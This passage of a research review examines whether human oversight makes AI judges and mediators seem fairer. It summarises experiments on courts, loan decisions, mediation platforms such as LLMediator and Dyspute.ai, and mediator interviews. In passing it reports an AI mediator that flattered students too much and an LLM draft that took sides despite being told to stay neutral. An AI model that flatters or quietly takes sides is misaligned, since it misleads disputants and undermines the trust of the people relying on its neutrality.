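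All three descriptions can be true together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that White participants rate the human court 4.6, the algorithm 4.0 and the hybrid court 4.6, while Black participants rate them 4.3, 4.0 and 4.1. The gap between the human court and the algorithm is smaller among Black participants (0.3 points instead of 0.6), but the hybrid court closes only a third of it, and they rate the hybrid court half a point lower than White participants do. Human review could therefore close less of the gap for Black participants even though their gap was smaller to begin with.

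Fine and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants, whose fairness ratings show how much the pattern can vary between two kinds of case.

| Participants and decision | Judge using expertise alone | Judge using AI and expertise | Judge relying fully on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, bail | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.09 |
| Hispanic, bail | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.21 |
| White, bail | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.15 |
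| Black, sentencing | 3.59 | 3.32 | 3.49 |
| Hispanic, sentencing | 3.44 | 3.37 | 3.09 |
| White, sentencing | 3.41 | 3.37 | 3.21 |

In five of the six rows, the judge who used both AI and expertise scored higher than the one who relied fully on AI. The exception was Black participants rating a sentencing decision, who gave the combination the lowest score of the three, 0.17 points below complete reliance on AI. Each average comes from only about 100 people, so this reversal could easily be due to chance, although the overall interaction between race, type of decision and use of AI was statistically significant.

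Fine and colleagues conclude that Black participants saw AI-augmented decisions as fairer than White and Hispanic participants did. The average ratings support this for a judge who relied fully on AI in sentencing, but not for a judge who used both AI and their own judgment. Black participants rated the second judge about as fair as other participants did for bail, and slightly less fair for sentencing.

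Distrust of human discretion could explain why a reviewer reassures some Black participants less. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite research by Green and Chen in which people who received an algorithm's advice about bail were more likely to depart from it in ways that hurt Black defendants and helped White ones. Some defendants may therefore see a reviewer who can overrule an algorithm as a risk rather than a safeguard. In an experiment by Miller and Keiser, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had few Black officers.

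But this explanation does not fit all the evidence. A judge who works without AI has the most discretion, and Black participants in the study by Fine and colleagues gave that judge their highest ratings for both bail and sentencing. They may have distrusted the combination of judge and AI for another reason, such as doubt about who would take responsibility if both contributed to a harsh sentence.

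Politics also matters, since the 2026 result applied to Black liberals instead of Black participants as a whole. In the 2023 experiment, Republicans gave higher fairness ratings than Democrats, and people who identified with neither party gave the lowest. Black participants also gave higher ratings than others, mostly because they expected the procedures to be more accurate. However, these differences are in ratings of the procedures overall and do not show whether human review raised fairness ratings more for one group than another. The sample was also unusual, as 63% were men and more than three quarters had at least a four-year college degree.

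### When oversight made no difference

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found no benefit from human oversight in a study of 267 people. Participants read that a bank had refused Kim's online application for a loan to buy a house or go on holiday. Some read that the decision system was fully automated, and others that a bank employee would oversee the decision if the system's confidence was low. The researchers also varied whether the bank explained the refusal and whether Kim could appeal.

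Ratings of procedural fairness were almost identical with and without oversight (p = .95). Yurrita and colleagues also found the data about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one, which they call moderate evidence.

Sample size may explain part of the disagreement with the other experiments. Yurrita and colleagues planned their loan study to detect a medium effect, about half a standard deviation between two groups. In the 2023 experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, low human involvement scored only about an eighth of a standard deviation higher than the algorithm. A study with about 130 people in each group would usually miss an effect that small. The loan study therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, at least for this kind of oversight, but does not rule out a small one.

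The loan study also had no condition in which a human decided alone, so it is unclear whether participants would have considered a human loan officer fairer than the algorithm. If not, there was no difference in perceived fairness for human review to reduce. In Nagtegaal's study, public employees considered an algorithm fairer for simple tasks and a human fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify. Many people may see a loan decision as a simple task because it relies on figures such as incomes and credit scores.

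The bank employee's limited role is another possible reason. In most of the other experiments, the human formally made every decision, even if they did little analysis. Kim's bank used a human on call, so the system would decide alone whenever it was confident, and participants could not tell whether anyone had seen Kim's application. People may want a human to have authority over each decision, which this arrangement does not provide. But the employee's limited role cannot be the whole explanation, because Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a human supervised every decision, and it also found no evidence that people considered a hybrid process fairer than a fully automated one. (That study was by a different Wang and colleagues from those who studied hiring.)

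The refusal of Kim's application may also have reduced the value of oversight. People tend to rate a process as less fair when it goes against them, and Yurrita and colleagues used a fictional applicant partly to weaken that effect. People still care who decides when the outcome is unfavorable, since the 2022 experiments found a clear gap even though John Smith lost every time. But a reviewer who approves a refusal has passed up a chance to help. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants did not learn the outcomes, so they never faced that situation. To find out whether it matters, researchers would need to vary the outcome and the human's role in the same experiment.

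Finally, some people may welcome human involvement while others worry about it, so the average fairness rating hardly changes. When Yurrita and colleagues invited comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, including some whose version already had a human overseer. Thirteen thought a human should make the final decision in every case. But 39 said algorithms help to remove human bias, and 47 valued the speed of a process without humans. In an exploratory analysis, human oversight slightly lowered ratings for consistency and lack of bias.

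The right to appeal had a much clearer effect than oversight, accounting for about 14% of the variation in procedural fairness that the other factors left unexplained. In one version of the appeal, Kim could object and send more information, and the same system would reconsider. In another, a human who had not taken part in the original decision would make a new one using the original information. Both versions raised procedural fairness by about the same amount, but participants considered the human appeal more ethical.

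Even with an appeal, participants did not think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could send more information and −0.65 when a new human would decide. In their comments, 47 participants wanted applicants to be able to discuss the decision with a human, which neither the overseer nor the appeals offered.

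## Do the findings hold in mediation, where the parties can refuse?

Kim could appeal against the bank's refusal of a loan but could not overrule it, and John Smith and almost everyone else in the experiments on human review were in the same position. In mediation, the tenant can refuse to sign, so she can already stop the machine's proposal from taking effect, as the human reviewer could in those experiments. Requiring a mediator to approve the proposal as well may therefore add little.

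### How the right to refuse could replace a reviewer

This argument is strongest if people mainly want a human to have authority over the outcome. In the 2026 court experiments, even a judge's brief review satisfied most participants. In mediation, the tenant and the landlord already make the final decision. If a judge's approval matters because it turns a machine's recommendation into a human decision, the disputants' signatures should do the same, whether or not a mediator also signs.

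Being able to refuse does much less for someone who wants to be heard. If the program ignores what the tenant writes about the stain, she can reject its proposal, but that will not make anyone listen to her. In slides for a UNCITRAL (2026) panel, a speaker points out that if feeling heard helps a mediated agreement last, settlement rates alone cannot show whether AI mediation works. Being able to refuse also doesn't give the tenant anyone to hold responsible. If she signs and later regrets it, the landlord can reply that she chose the deal herself.

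The right to refuse protects disputants from mistakes only when they can recognise a bad proposal. Suppose the fair figure for the deposit is $1,500 because the move-in checklist mentions the stain, but the program misses this and proposes $1,150. The tenant thinks she has an 80% chance of winning $1,500 in court, which would cost her $250 in fees and lost pay. Court is then worth 0.8 × $1,500 − $250 = $950 to her, so she accepts the $1,150 and loses $350 through the program's mistake. If she put her chances at 50%, court would be worth $500 and she would accept even less. She would refuse only a proposal worse than what she expects from court. A mediator who opened the checklist would catch the error in both cases.

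The lease dispute that Myer Sankary mediated is one example of what can happen when parties give up the right to refuse. According to the Program on Negotiation, Sankary kept ChatGPT's figure of $275,000 to himself and asked both sides to agree to accept it, unseen, if they remained deadlocked. They agreed, went back to bargaining and settled at $270,000. Apparently they preferred a figure of their own to one that would be imposed on them. But a sealed figure from a retired judge might have had the same effect, since they would still have been avoiding an unknown number.

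If the right to refuse does replace a human reviewer, people should mind an AI mediator less than an AI judge, and adding a human should raise acceptance less in an AI-run mediation than in an AI-run court. Most of the research on mediation concerns only the first prediction.

### Scepticism that fades with use

Hai Jin Park, a law professor in Seoul and former judge, studied court-annexed mediation, which a court offers to people who have brought a case. *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025), the summary of Park's conference paper, describes a web-based experiment that gave AI two separate roles, a procedural one in which a chatbot acted as the mediator and a substantive one in which AI drafted the settlement plan. A court could adopt either without the other, so it helps to know which one people object to.

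Participants were significantly sceptical of AI mediation at first, but much less so after they had gone through the process and read the proposal. They often rated AI-drafted plans as fairer than human ones, but neither AI drafting nor the chatbot significantly affected their willingness to accept the plan or their satisfaction with the mediation.

These results look very different from those of Chen and colleagues, whose participants consistently rated an AI judge as less fair than a human one. But Chen and colleagues asked about the fairness of the procedure, while Park's participants judged the fairness of a plan, which is closer to the fairness of an outcome. Someone could think a plan divides the money fairly and still dislike getting it from a chatbot. Satisfaction with the mediation is closer to what Chen and colleagues measured, and the AI did not significantly reduce it.

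In *Mediating under the Shadow of AI*, the summary of a later talk, Park (2026) reported that perceptions of fairness and accuracy "fully mediated acceptance and satisfaction". In the statistical sense of "mediated", this means that AI drafting affected acceptance by changing those perceptions and had no detectable effect beyond them. This is compatible with the earlier finding that AI drafting made no significant difference to acceptance.

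For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that AI drafting raises a plan's fairness rating by 0.3 points, and that each extra point of fairness raises willingness to accept by 0.4 points. AI drafting should then raise willingness by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 points. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a difference that small could easily arise by chance, so a direct comparison would probably miss it. The same experiment could still detect each of the two steps clearly. However, the second step, from fairness to willingness, is only a correlation, as in the American breakdown of the fairness gap.

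Park concludes that AI can make mediation both more efficient and more legitimate, provided that the parties keep control of the decision. The results are consistent with that condition, but Park did not test it, because the study covered only mediation. A test would have to give some people a proposal they could refuse and others the same proposal as a binding award.

The fading scepticism may matter more for oversight than the final ratings do. People in an experiment have already agreed to take part, but a real litigant who distrusts the chatbot may refuse mediation before that distrust has had a chance to fade. If so, a human would be most useful when the parties decide whether to take part. A mediator who approves the final draft would be less useful, because most of the scepticism would have gone by the time the parties decide whether to sign.

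A general explanation of the rules raised acceptance when a chatbot mediated, but a case-specific explanation lowered it when a human had written the proposal. In the German experiment with refusal letters, by contrast, case-specific reasons raised the ratings of both human and automated decisions. Perhaps people want to understand a decision they must live with, but look for flaws in the reasons for a proposal they can refuse. If that is right, a mediator who adds detailed reasons of their own to a proposal could make the parties less likely to accept it.

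A procedure would be hybrid if a human mediator presented an AI-drafted plan or a chatbot presented a human-drafted one. Park's two summaries give the effects of the chatbot and of AI drafting, but no separate result for either hybrid. Neither summary mentions a human checking the AI's plan before the parties saw it.

### Approval on condition of oversight

*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 488 people in Germany about a dispute much like the one over the deposit. Julia, a tenant, takes her landlord Alex to a small claims court because he was slow to repair a pipe. A court mediator greets them, encourages them to settle and shows them to tablets. An AI tool then conducts the rest of the mediation. It warns Alex that he could face extra damages, reminds Julia that he did make the repair, and asks each of them what terms they would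 accept. They agree on a month's free rent, and the tool drafts the settlement for them to sign.

Respondents described the risks and benefits in their own words. For mediation, the risk they mentioned most often was AI errors, followed by the lack of a human element, such as empathy. The main benefits they saw were saving time and money. When asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, they gave an average rating of 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly in favor of the benefits.

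Some respondents approved of AI mediation only if a human oversaw it. Kieslich and colleagues grouped these answers under "Good but only with human oversight", a category they did not use for the benefits of AI legal advice, which the survey also covered. One respondent wanted lawyers "sitting in the background", and another wanted a human to check the AI's output beforehand.

Another respondent thought that AI could assess the facts and help people settle out of court, but that in court proceedings "it is ultimately the judge who must decide". The argument that the right to refuse is enough depends on this distinction between settlements and court decisions. But this is only one person's comment, and the people who asked for oversight of mediation evidently disagreed with that argument.

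Participants may have had different ideas of what they were judging. Kieslich and colleagues describe AI mediation as a tool that replaces a human judge and proposes a solution, which could mean anything from a recommendation to a binding decision. The mediator in the story tells Julia and Alex that they will have a say in the outcome, but a reader who still pictured an AI judge would naturally want a human in charge.

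The story also shows how the right to refuse can fail as a safeguard. The tool that helps Alex and Julia reach a settlement also tells them about the law. If it is wrong about the extra damages, Alex will misjudge both the settlement and his chances in court, so he can't reliably decide whether to refuse. The court mediator could correct the mistake, but in the story the mediator only greets the parties and hands them over to the tool.

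Kieslich and colleagues found views ranging from a firm preference for humans to a preference for AI. The survey shows that some members of the public want oversight in mediation, but because all the respondents read the same story, it cannot show whether they would have rated AI mediation higher if the mediator had done more.

### Disputes in which people walked away

People may say they would accept a proposal but then reject it in the middle of an argument. Hale and Gratch placed 164 Americans in a simulated dispute where they could refuse a deal. Each played an online seller whose buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and accused the seller of sending the wrong one. Buyer and seller had also posted bad reviews of each other. They bargained by text over a refund, the reviews and apologies, and after eight messages either could propose a final deal or walk away. Sellers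 could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a good deal but got no bonus if the talks failed.

Some disputes had no mediator. In others, after each message, an AI model rated the need to step in, and a larger model wrote to the parties if the rating was high enough. The rest had an untrained human mediator, recruited online, who read essentially the same instructions as the AI. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most.

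| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal | Share without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

The differences are not statistically significant (p = .53). The groups were so small that the AI could plausibly have reduced the share of failed talks by as much as 30 percentage points, or increased it by as much as 8, compared with the human mediators. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that people settle more readily with an AI mediator, and no sign that they refuse more often.

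More than half of all the disputes ended without a deal, even though sellers then lost their bonus. This figure includes refusals by a machine as well as by people, because a language model, GPT-4o, played every buyer and could also walk away. It therefore doesn't show by itself how willing people are to refuse. In a sample conversation in Hale and Gratch's paper, the seller refuses to go on negotiating and the software then formally ends the talks.

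The AI mediators took 38% of their opportunities to suggest a trade-off, such as a returned jersey for a full refund, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Negative emotion in the sellers' writing fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the AI's messages, while the human mediators' messages had no significant effect. These emotion scores came from a language model, and they matched human judgements moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear.

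Hale and Gratch did not test a hybrid procedure or report how fair the sellers thought the mediation was. They mention earlier research in which human mediators achieved better outcomes when their behaviour more closely matched a language model's later suggestions. Mediators who received such suggestions during the session might also do better. But skilled mediators may already make the good choices a model would suggest, in which case the suggestions would add nothing.

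*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* compared an AI mediator with professional human mediators and found almost identical gains in trust. On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 among students who prepared with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 among those who prepared with a human. The groups were small, with 20 students in one and 18 in the other.

The trust may have had a drawback. The AI made affirming remarks in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators, and students complained that it was "too positive". After talking to the AI, students on average rated the issues in dispute as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important. Disputants who become more attached to their demands are harder to settle with, even if they trust the mediator. New instructions later reduced the AI's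 share of affirming messages to 16.8%.

This system is hybrid by design because it ends by writing a report for a human mediator, who then takes over. But the experiment stopped before the mediator took over. During the conversation, another AI component reviewed each message and approved or rejected it before the student saw it. A mediator who read only the final report might not realise that the AI had been agreeing with everybody.

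### An automated mediator that passed for a person

*Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (Zancanaro, Stock and colleagues, 2019) studied 48 pairs of students at the University of Haifa, each with one Hebrew speaker and one Arabic speaker. The partners sat in separate rooms and built a comic strip about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict out of ready-made pictures and sentences.

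Half the pairs had a human mediator, who wrote to them through a chat window. The other half had a program that estimated how much each sentence would inflame or calm the other side. If the story stayed bland, the program sent a message encouraging the students to express their own views. Once the story became heated, it sent one asking for ideas about resolving the conflict. Two doctoral students who specialised in the conflict helped write these messages and served as the human mediators.

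The students did not know whether their mediator was a program or a human. Asked whether the mediator favoured their partner, their answers averaged 1.40 for the program and 1.46 for the human, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much"). Zancanaro and colleagues tested these averages and found them close enough to count as equivalent. The question covers only one part of fairness, neutrality, and leaves out voice and respect. Trust was clearly lower for the program, at 4.44 compared with 5.15.

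The students must have trusted the program less mainly because of what it did, rather than because they distrusted machines. Of the 48 students who had the program, 36 thought it was a person and 12 thought it was a computer. Six of the 48 who had a human mediator also thought it was a computer. If that belief alone explained the lower trust, the difference of six students would have to account for the whole gap, which adds up to 0.71 × 48 ≈ 34 points. That is 5.7 points for each of the six, but ratings on a scale from 1 to 6 can differ by at most 5. Perhaps the program's stock messages seemed less responsive than those of someone following the story.

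Most of these students already believed that a person was mediating, so nominal human involvement, such as putting a mediator's name on the program's messages, could have done little to raise their trust. A human who rewrote the messages might have done more, but the experiment had no hybrid condition to test this. The students also had no settlement to accept or refuse, and neither kind of mediator made them significantly more willing to compromise over the conflict itself.

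### A human who delivers the software's advice

An experiment at Aarhus University in Denmark came closer to testing a hybrid procedure. Its 286 participants worked in pairs, representing two owners who wanted to split up a technology company. After a first round of talks, each negotiator privately answered questions about the disagreement in a software program. The program estimated how flexible the two sides were and selected advice, such as breaking a large issue into smaller ones. It followed fixed rules rather than using a language model, and the negotiators decided the terms of any deal.

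Some negotiators used only the software, on a screen. Others had a trained human mediator who took them through the same questions and gave them the same advice. A third group heard the advice from an operator in the next room, who spoke through a Telenoid, a small robot with a minimal human appearance. Pairs in a control group took a short break instead.

| Who delivered the advice | Effect on reaching agreement, compared with no mediation | Satisfaction with the result (1 to 7) |
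|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no mediation) | – | 3.92 |
| Human mediator | 0.17 | 4.55 |
| Screen | 0.30 | 4.82 |
| Robot with a human operator | 0.41 | 5.11 |

In the first column of figures, 0 means no effect. Pairs with a human mediator and pairs who used the screen did not differ significantly in how often they agreed or how satisfied they were. The three kinds of mediation also did not differ significantly in whether people thought the mediator had led them to a fair agreement.

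The human mediators had to follow a script, so they could not correct the software or replace its advice. They acted much like a mediator who passes on an AI's proposals unchanged. Using a human in this role brought no clear gain in agreement or perceived fairness. However, negotiators who dealt with the human or the robot were more likely than those who used the screen to feel that the mediator had helped them address problems. There was also weaker evidence that the human and the robot increased trust in the other party.

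The robot did best, but that is hard to count as a success for human involvement, because a person was involved in both the robot and face-to-face mediation. The robot's lead over the face-to-face mediator in reaching agreement was also borderline statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the robot's unfamiliarity encouraged creative thinking. Half the agreements in the robot group included solutions beyond the options given to the negotiators, compared with 29% in the human group.

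The screen group had only 44 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the human mediator. It also didn't include a human who looks at the case and changes the proposal, which is the part of oversight that the checklist example depends on.

### Evidence borrowed from the courts

None of these studies measured whether people accept an AI mediator more readily when a human reviews its proposals, so the case for hybrid mediation rests largely on studies of adjudication. If people mainly want a human to have authority, the court experiments exaggerate what a reviewer would add in mediation, because the disputants already have that authority. But the experiments may understate the benefit if people mainly want attention, since listening is a larger part of a mediator's job than of a judge's.

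*Can Computers Be Fair?* (Sela, 2018) compared how people experienced procedural justice in online mediation and online arbitration, with software running some of the procedures and humans running others. An experiment that added software with a human reviewer to both processes would test whether a reviewer matters less when people can refuse, as they can in mediation.

Such a test needs many participants. Suppose a reviewer raises fairness ratings by 0.4 points in arbitration but only 0.1 in mediation, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Researchers would need about 780 people in each of four groups (software with and without a reviewer, in each process) to have an 80% chance of detecting this 0.3-point difference. That is roughly 3,100 people in total, three times as many as Park recruited.

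Even a large online experiment would leave out the pressure of a real dispute. In December 2024, researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Fudan University registered *Using AI in Small-loan Mediation* (2024), a field experiment on disputes over small loans. A borrower who refuses a settlement still has to deal with the debt, so the right to refuse may protect them much less than it protects someone answering a questionnaire.

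## What do parties and mediators want the human to do?

Interviews and surveys can show what people would want a human reviewer to do, but not whether the reviewer makes disputants more likely to settle. In Choi's 2025 study of potential mediation clients, published in *Conflict Resolution Quarterly*, people accepted AI more readily when the mediator used it to prepare than during the session.

Choi started from a standard model of why people adopt technology, in which expected usefulness is a major factor. Potential clients judged usefulness separately for each task. Their acceptance also depended on whether they trusted the mediator to use AI responsibly. A client who knows nothing about the software may accept it because she trusts the mediator who chose it. If so, a well-known local mediator would reassure her more than an unnamed reviewer.

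People may prefer AI in preparation because they expect somebody to listen to them in the session itself. They may also assume that the mediator will catch any earlier mistake, though early mistakes can be harder to notice. If the AI's summary of the deposit dispute leaves out the checklist's note about the stain, the mediator may never ask about it, and the tenant won't know why, whereas she could object if the AI made the same mistake in front of her. Keeping AI out of the session may therefore help clients feel heard more than it protects them from errors.

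### Three ways to use AI during the session

*LLMediator* describes a platform that shows how much a mediator's control can vary when AI is used in a session. Its designers tried it on an invented dispute in which John sold Jane a camera that arrived broken, and John blamed the postal service.

The platform can reword what the parties write. If a message contains an insult, GPT-4 offers a calmer version, and the sender can send it, edit it or keep the original. The designers chose not to send the calmer version automatically because it might contain mistakes and people might resent losing their own words. In one example, a tenant threatens to take her landlord to court over a leak. The reworded message says it would be great to find a solution "before considering legal action". A landlord who saw only that message might underestimate how close she was to suing. The tenant is best placed to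 review the change because only she knows what she meant.

The platform can also draft a message when a mediator presses a button, and the mediator then edits, sends or discards it. According to *Robots in the Middle*, a mediator who intervenes has to decide what kind of intervention to make and how to word it. A mediator who tells the model to ask about insurance delegates only the wording, while one who just presses the button delegates both decisions, at least until they read the draft.

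In one test, the mediator wanted the parties to clarify the camera's model, value and condition. The AI's draft contained a request for these details, but also a statement to John that part of the responsibility lay in the packaging, although the AI had been instructed not to take sides. A mediator who noticed this could delete the sentence before John saw it.

When AI intervenes alone, the same kind of draft goes straight to both parties, so John would see a supposedly neutral mediator siding with Jane. The designers offered this mode only as an experiment and said it needed considerable study before real use. The general quality of the messages may not be the main obstacle. Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, found that observers who did not know which interventions were the AI's preferred them two to one over those of novice human mediators.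 But John could stop trusting a mediator after one partisan sentence, even if every other message is excellent.

Having a mediator approve each message is no guarantee either. The designers warned that a mediator might settle for the AI's approach when another would work better, or rely on the draft to find out what the parties had written. In their prototype, the model received only the ten latest messages. If the tenant mentioned the checklist in her third message and the mediator requested a draft after the twentieth, the model's input would not include the checklist. The mediator would notice the omission only if they had read the conversation as well as the draft. Newer models can process far longer conversations, but they can still miss details.

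The designers also had not tested whether checking a draft takes less time than writing a message. If it doesn't, mediators have a reason to check less carefully.

### What mediators would hand over

Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Sixteen of the 21 were interested in AI that would support a session without taking it over. Ten wanted live notes or suggested questions, and eight wanted help drafting the final agreement, which could take one mediator up to seven hours. Many of these mediators wanted AI in the session itself, where Choi's potential clients were less willing to accept it.

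Sophie, a divorce mediator, wanted AI to tell people their chances of doing better elsewhere. She thought clients sometimes overestimate their case but a mediator cannot tell them so. However, eleven of the 21 mediators did challenge unrealistic expectations themselves. Sophie also imagined a future in which AI ran the sessions while she read transcripts and was "summoned only if there's an issue".

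Lina argued that AI could replace judges, who weigh evidence and decide who is right, but not mediators, who have to build trust and deal with emotion. Her argument challenges the idea that AI needs less human help in mediation because the parties can refuse its proposals. Being able to refuse limits the harm a bad mediator can do, but it does not make the mediator better at building trust or dealing with emotion.

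The interviews also suggest that good mediators do things their training doesn't cover. American mediators typically get about 40 hours of training. Zara, who handles workplace disputes, said she sometimes broke the rules when it felt right. Stephen described a divorce in which "the husband wanted the wife on the street". He stepped in and worked on the husband until the terms were fair, but Sophie thought pushing people towards an agreement went beyond her role. Ana sometimes accepts divorce cases with signs of domestic violence, if the client has clearly decided that leaving quickly matters more than what she might win in court.

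This complicates the job of a human who oversees an AI mediator. Suppose the AI stays strictly neutral while a wife agrees to terms that leave her without a home. A reviewer who only checks whether the AI followed the rules would approve the transcript. A reviewer like Stephen would step in, but the husband might reasonably ask whether the mediator was still neutral. The interviews include only the mediators' accounts, so they cannot show how often breaking the rules helped the people involved.

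### Could an AI assistant make more work?

To explore how AI might help, Garcia Ayala and colleagues designed three imaginary agents, each based on a difficult case from the interviews. They concluded that mediators would have to supervise the agents, sometimes resist them, and defend them to the parties.

The planning agent would privately alert a mediator who strayed from an agreed plan. It is based on a case in which Caleb was mediating between Central American and Armenian students with a junior colleague, Jose, who used Spanish slang with the Central American group. Garcia Ayala and colleagues argue that an alert about the slang would be a mistake, because the slang helped Jose build rapport. But Caleb recalled that Jose also got caught up in the students' emotions and began judging them, after which the Armenian students withdrew, so an alert might have helped. Caleb would have had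 to decide whether the alert was right while trying to keep the peace between two groups with a history of violence.

Another agent would show on a screen how far apart the parties were and where they might agree. If a lawyer made an extreme demand as a tactic, the screen would show it as a genuine position, making agreement look less likely. The mediator could leave the demand on the screen and let it discourage everyone, or remove it and seem to side against the lawyer.

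A third agent would screen cases for signs of partner violence and recommend stopping when the risk was high. That recommendation could block the quick settlement Ana's clients had chosen, unless Ana overrode it. She would then have to justify ignoring a safety warning, which she does not have to do now. The agent would also make mistakes, since an abuser can seem calm and a frightened victim incoherent.

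Nobody has built or tested these agents, so the extra work is a prediction. It could well be smaller than the time AI saves. If Ivy could check an AI-drafted agreement in one hour instead of spending seven hours writing it, she would have six hours left to supervise other tools. Garcia Ayala and colleagues also suggest narrower uses, such as letting a mediator ask the AI whether a session contains any evidence of coercion. The mediator would then decide when to consult the AI and would not have to handle alerts mid-conversation.

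### When AI suggests the number

Lina also described a case in which AI suggested a settlement figure, the parties fixed on it, and the talks stalled. Myer Sankary also asked ChatGPT for a figure when he mediated a lease dispute, but those talks went better. According to the Program on Negotiation, both sides asked about the secret figure after they had signed, and both remained satisfied with their deal when they heard it.

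Secrecy may explain the difference. If Sankary had announced $275,000, the guarantor would have had a reason never to offer more, and the landlord would have had a reason never to take less. Neither side knew the number, so they couldn't argue from it. Sankary's main contribution was deciding how to use the number, which would have been necessary no matter how accurate it was. But these are only two cases, and they may have differed in many other ways.

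The opposite problem is that the parties may ignore the AI's number. The Wolters Kluwer blog post *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* predicts that people are unlikely to take a figure seriously if they think the AI plucked it "from thin air". After a long day of mediation, people come to see that a late offer is probably the best they will get, but an AI could suggest the same amount in the first minute without convincing anyone. If that is right, some of a mediator's hours with the parties are useful even when they do not improve the offer.

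### A company that put the human back

Adri, an AI mediator from the American company Dyspute.ai, proposes a figure near the start to avoid what the company's founder, the lawyer Renee Jackson, calls "gamesmanship". Jackson described the system in an interview for Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, and she has a commercial interest in it.

The company released a fully automated test version in March 2025. Jackson says "a big chunk" of the feedback came from people who would have felt more comfortable with "a human somewhere involved". The company rebuilt the system and relaunched it in January 2026. It now sells the system to mediators and mediation organisations, who invite the parties and decide in each case whether and when to step in.

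Jackson wants to handle disputes such as withheld security deposits, so a tenant and a landlord would be typical users. Adri privately asks each of them what happened, when, which documents matter and what outcome they would like. It then makes a non-binding proposal, such as $1,150. Each party votes to accept or reject it and can give Adri private feedback. If either rejects it, they can vote on revised proposals or make their own offers, at their own pace.

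The mediator can see the private chats, votes, feedback and documents. The system also notifies the mediator when a vote comes in or somebody has been silent for three days. Jackson advises a mediator with hundreds of cases to leave alone the ones that are going smoothly and step in when a case stalls or the parties have questions.

But a case can go smoothly and still be unfair. Ivy once held a 30-minute session that seemed to go well, then received a message from the husband saying that his wife was verbally abusive. She said she would not have noticed otherwise. On Dyspute.ai, a husband who was afraid of his wife might accept every proposal promptly, so the case would never stall. The mediator could find the problem in the private chats, but only if the husband had mentioned it there and the mediator chose to check a case that seemed to be going well.

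Dyspute.ai's voting rules create another risk that a mediator might need to manage. Each side can see how the other voted on a proposal, whereas mediators usually keep the answers secret unless both sides accept. Suppose the tenant accepts $1,150 and the landlord rejects it. He now knows that she would take $1,150 and can offer $1,000 instead. A mediator who steps in at that point can urge him to be reasonable but cannot undo the disclosure.

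Jackson says Adri avoids inventing facts because it works only from the case file. This should help, but the AI could still overlook something in the file, such as the checklist's note about the stain.

Mediation providers have also asked Jackson for a score showing how strong a party's claim is, much like the estimate Sophie wanted. Jackson has not built one, partly because language models tend to be too optimistic about a person's case. If the tenant's score indicated that she was sure to win, she might turn down a good offer and go to court.

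Jackson hoped to have a meaningful amount of data from pilot programmes by autumn 2026. Comparing cases with and without a mediator's intervention could be misleading, because mediators step in mostly when talks stall. Suppose 80 of 100 cases go smoothly and 72 of them settle without help, a rate of 90%. The other 20 stall, and a mediator helps settle ten that would otherwise have failed. Cases with a mediator would then have a settlement rate of only 50%, even though mediators had raised the total number of settlements from 72 to 82. To measure the mediators' effect, the company would have to choose at random which stalled cases mediators could enter.

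Even that would not show whether the new design satisfies the testers who asked for a human. They wanted someone "somewhere" in the process, which could mean someone to ask for help, someone to take responsibility for the result or someone to hear their story.

### What each arrangement offers

These wishes are easier to satisfy in some arrangements than in others.

| Arrangement | Someone to turn to | Someone responsible | Someone who listens |
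|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator prepares with AI and runs the session | The mediator, throughout | The mediator | The mediator |
| AI drafts messages and a mediator sends them | The mediator, throughout | The mediator, for every message | The mediator, if they read more than the draft |
| AI runs the talks and a mediator can step in | The mediator, if the parties can reach them | The mediator or their organisation | Mostly the AI, unless the mediator reads the chats or steps in |
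| AI mediates alone | Nobody during the talks | At most, the organisation that offers the service | Only the AI |

Responsibility is the easiest of the three to provide formally. UMass News (2026) reported new guidance under which dispute resolution professionals remain responsible for decisions they make with AI's help. A mediator can accept that responsibility for hundreds of cases at once, but then has very little time for each. Even so, the tenant gains something if she can complain to a named person who has to answer her.

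Giving parties a human to turn to takes more of a mediator's time, though not in every case. *LLMediator* cites a consumer dispute platform in Quebec on which 45% of cases settle while the parties negotiate and another 25% settle in mediation. If a service for deposit disputes had similar results, up to 55 of every 100 cases might need a mediator. The tenant also needs a way to call one. In Jackson's account, the mediator decides when to step in, so a tenant who is unhappy but keeps voting may never get help.

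Listening is the hardest to provide without taking up much of a mediator's time on each case. An AI can ask good questions and remember the answers, and the students who prepared for a roommate dispute with an AI came to trust it more. Some people may prefer to keep a human out of the conversation. When Kieslich and colleagues asked Germans about the benefits of AI mediation, the answers included neutrality and less emotional damage.

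For others, having a person listen may be the main reason to come to mediation. Mike, another mediator Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed, said that some people come "just to get things off their chest". They agree to disagree and go back to work without a written settlement. If an AI ran those sessions, a human assigned only to check the final agreement would have nothing to review.

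## How much does the human change the outcome?

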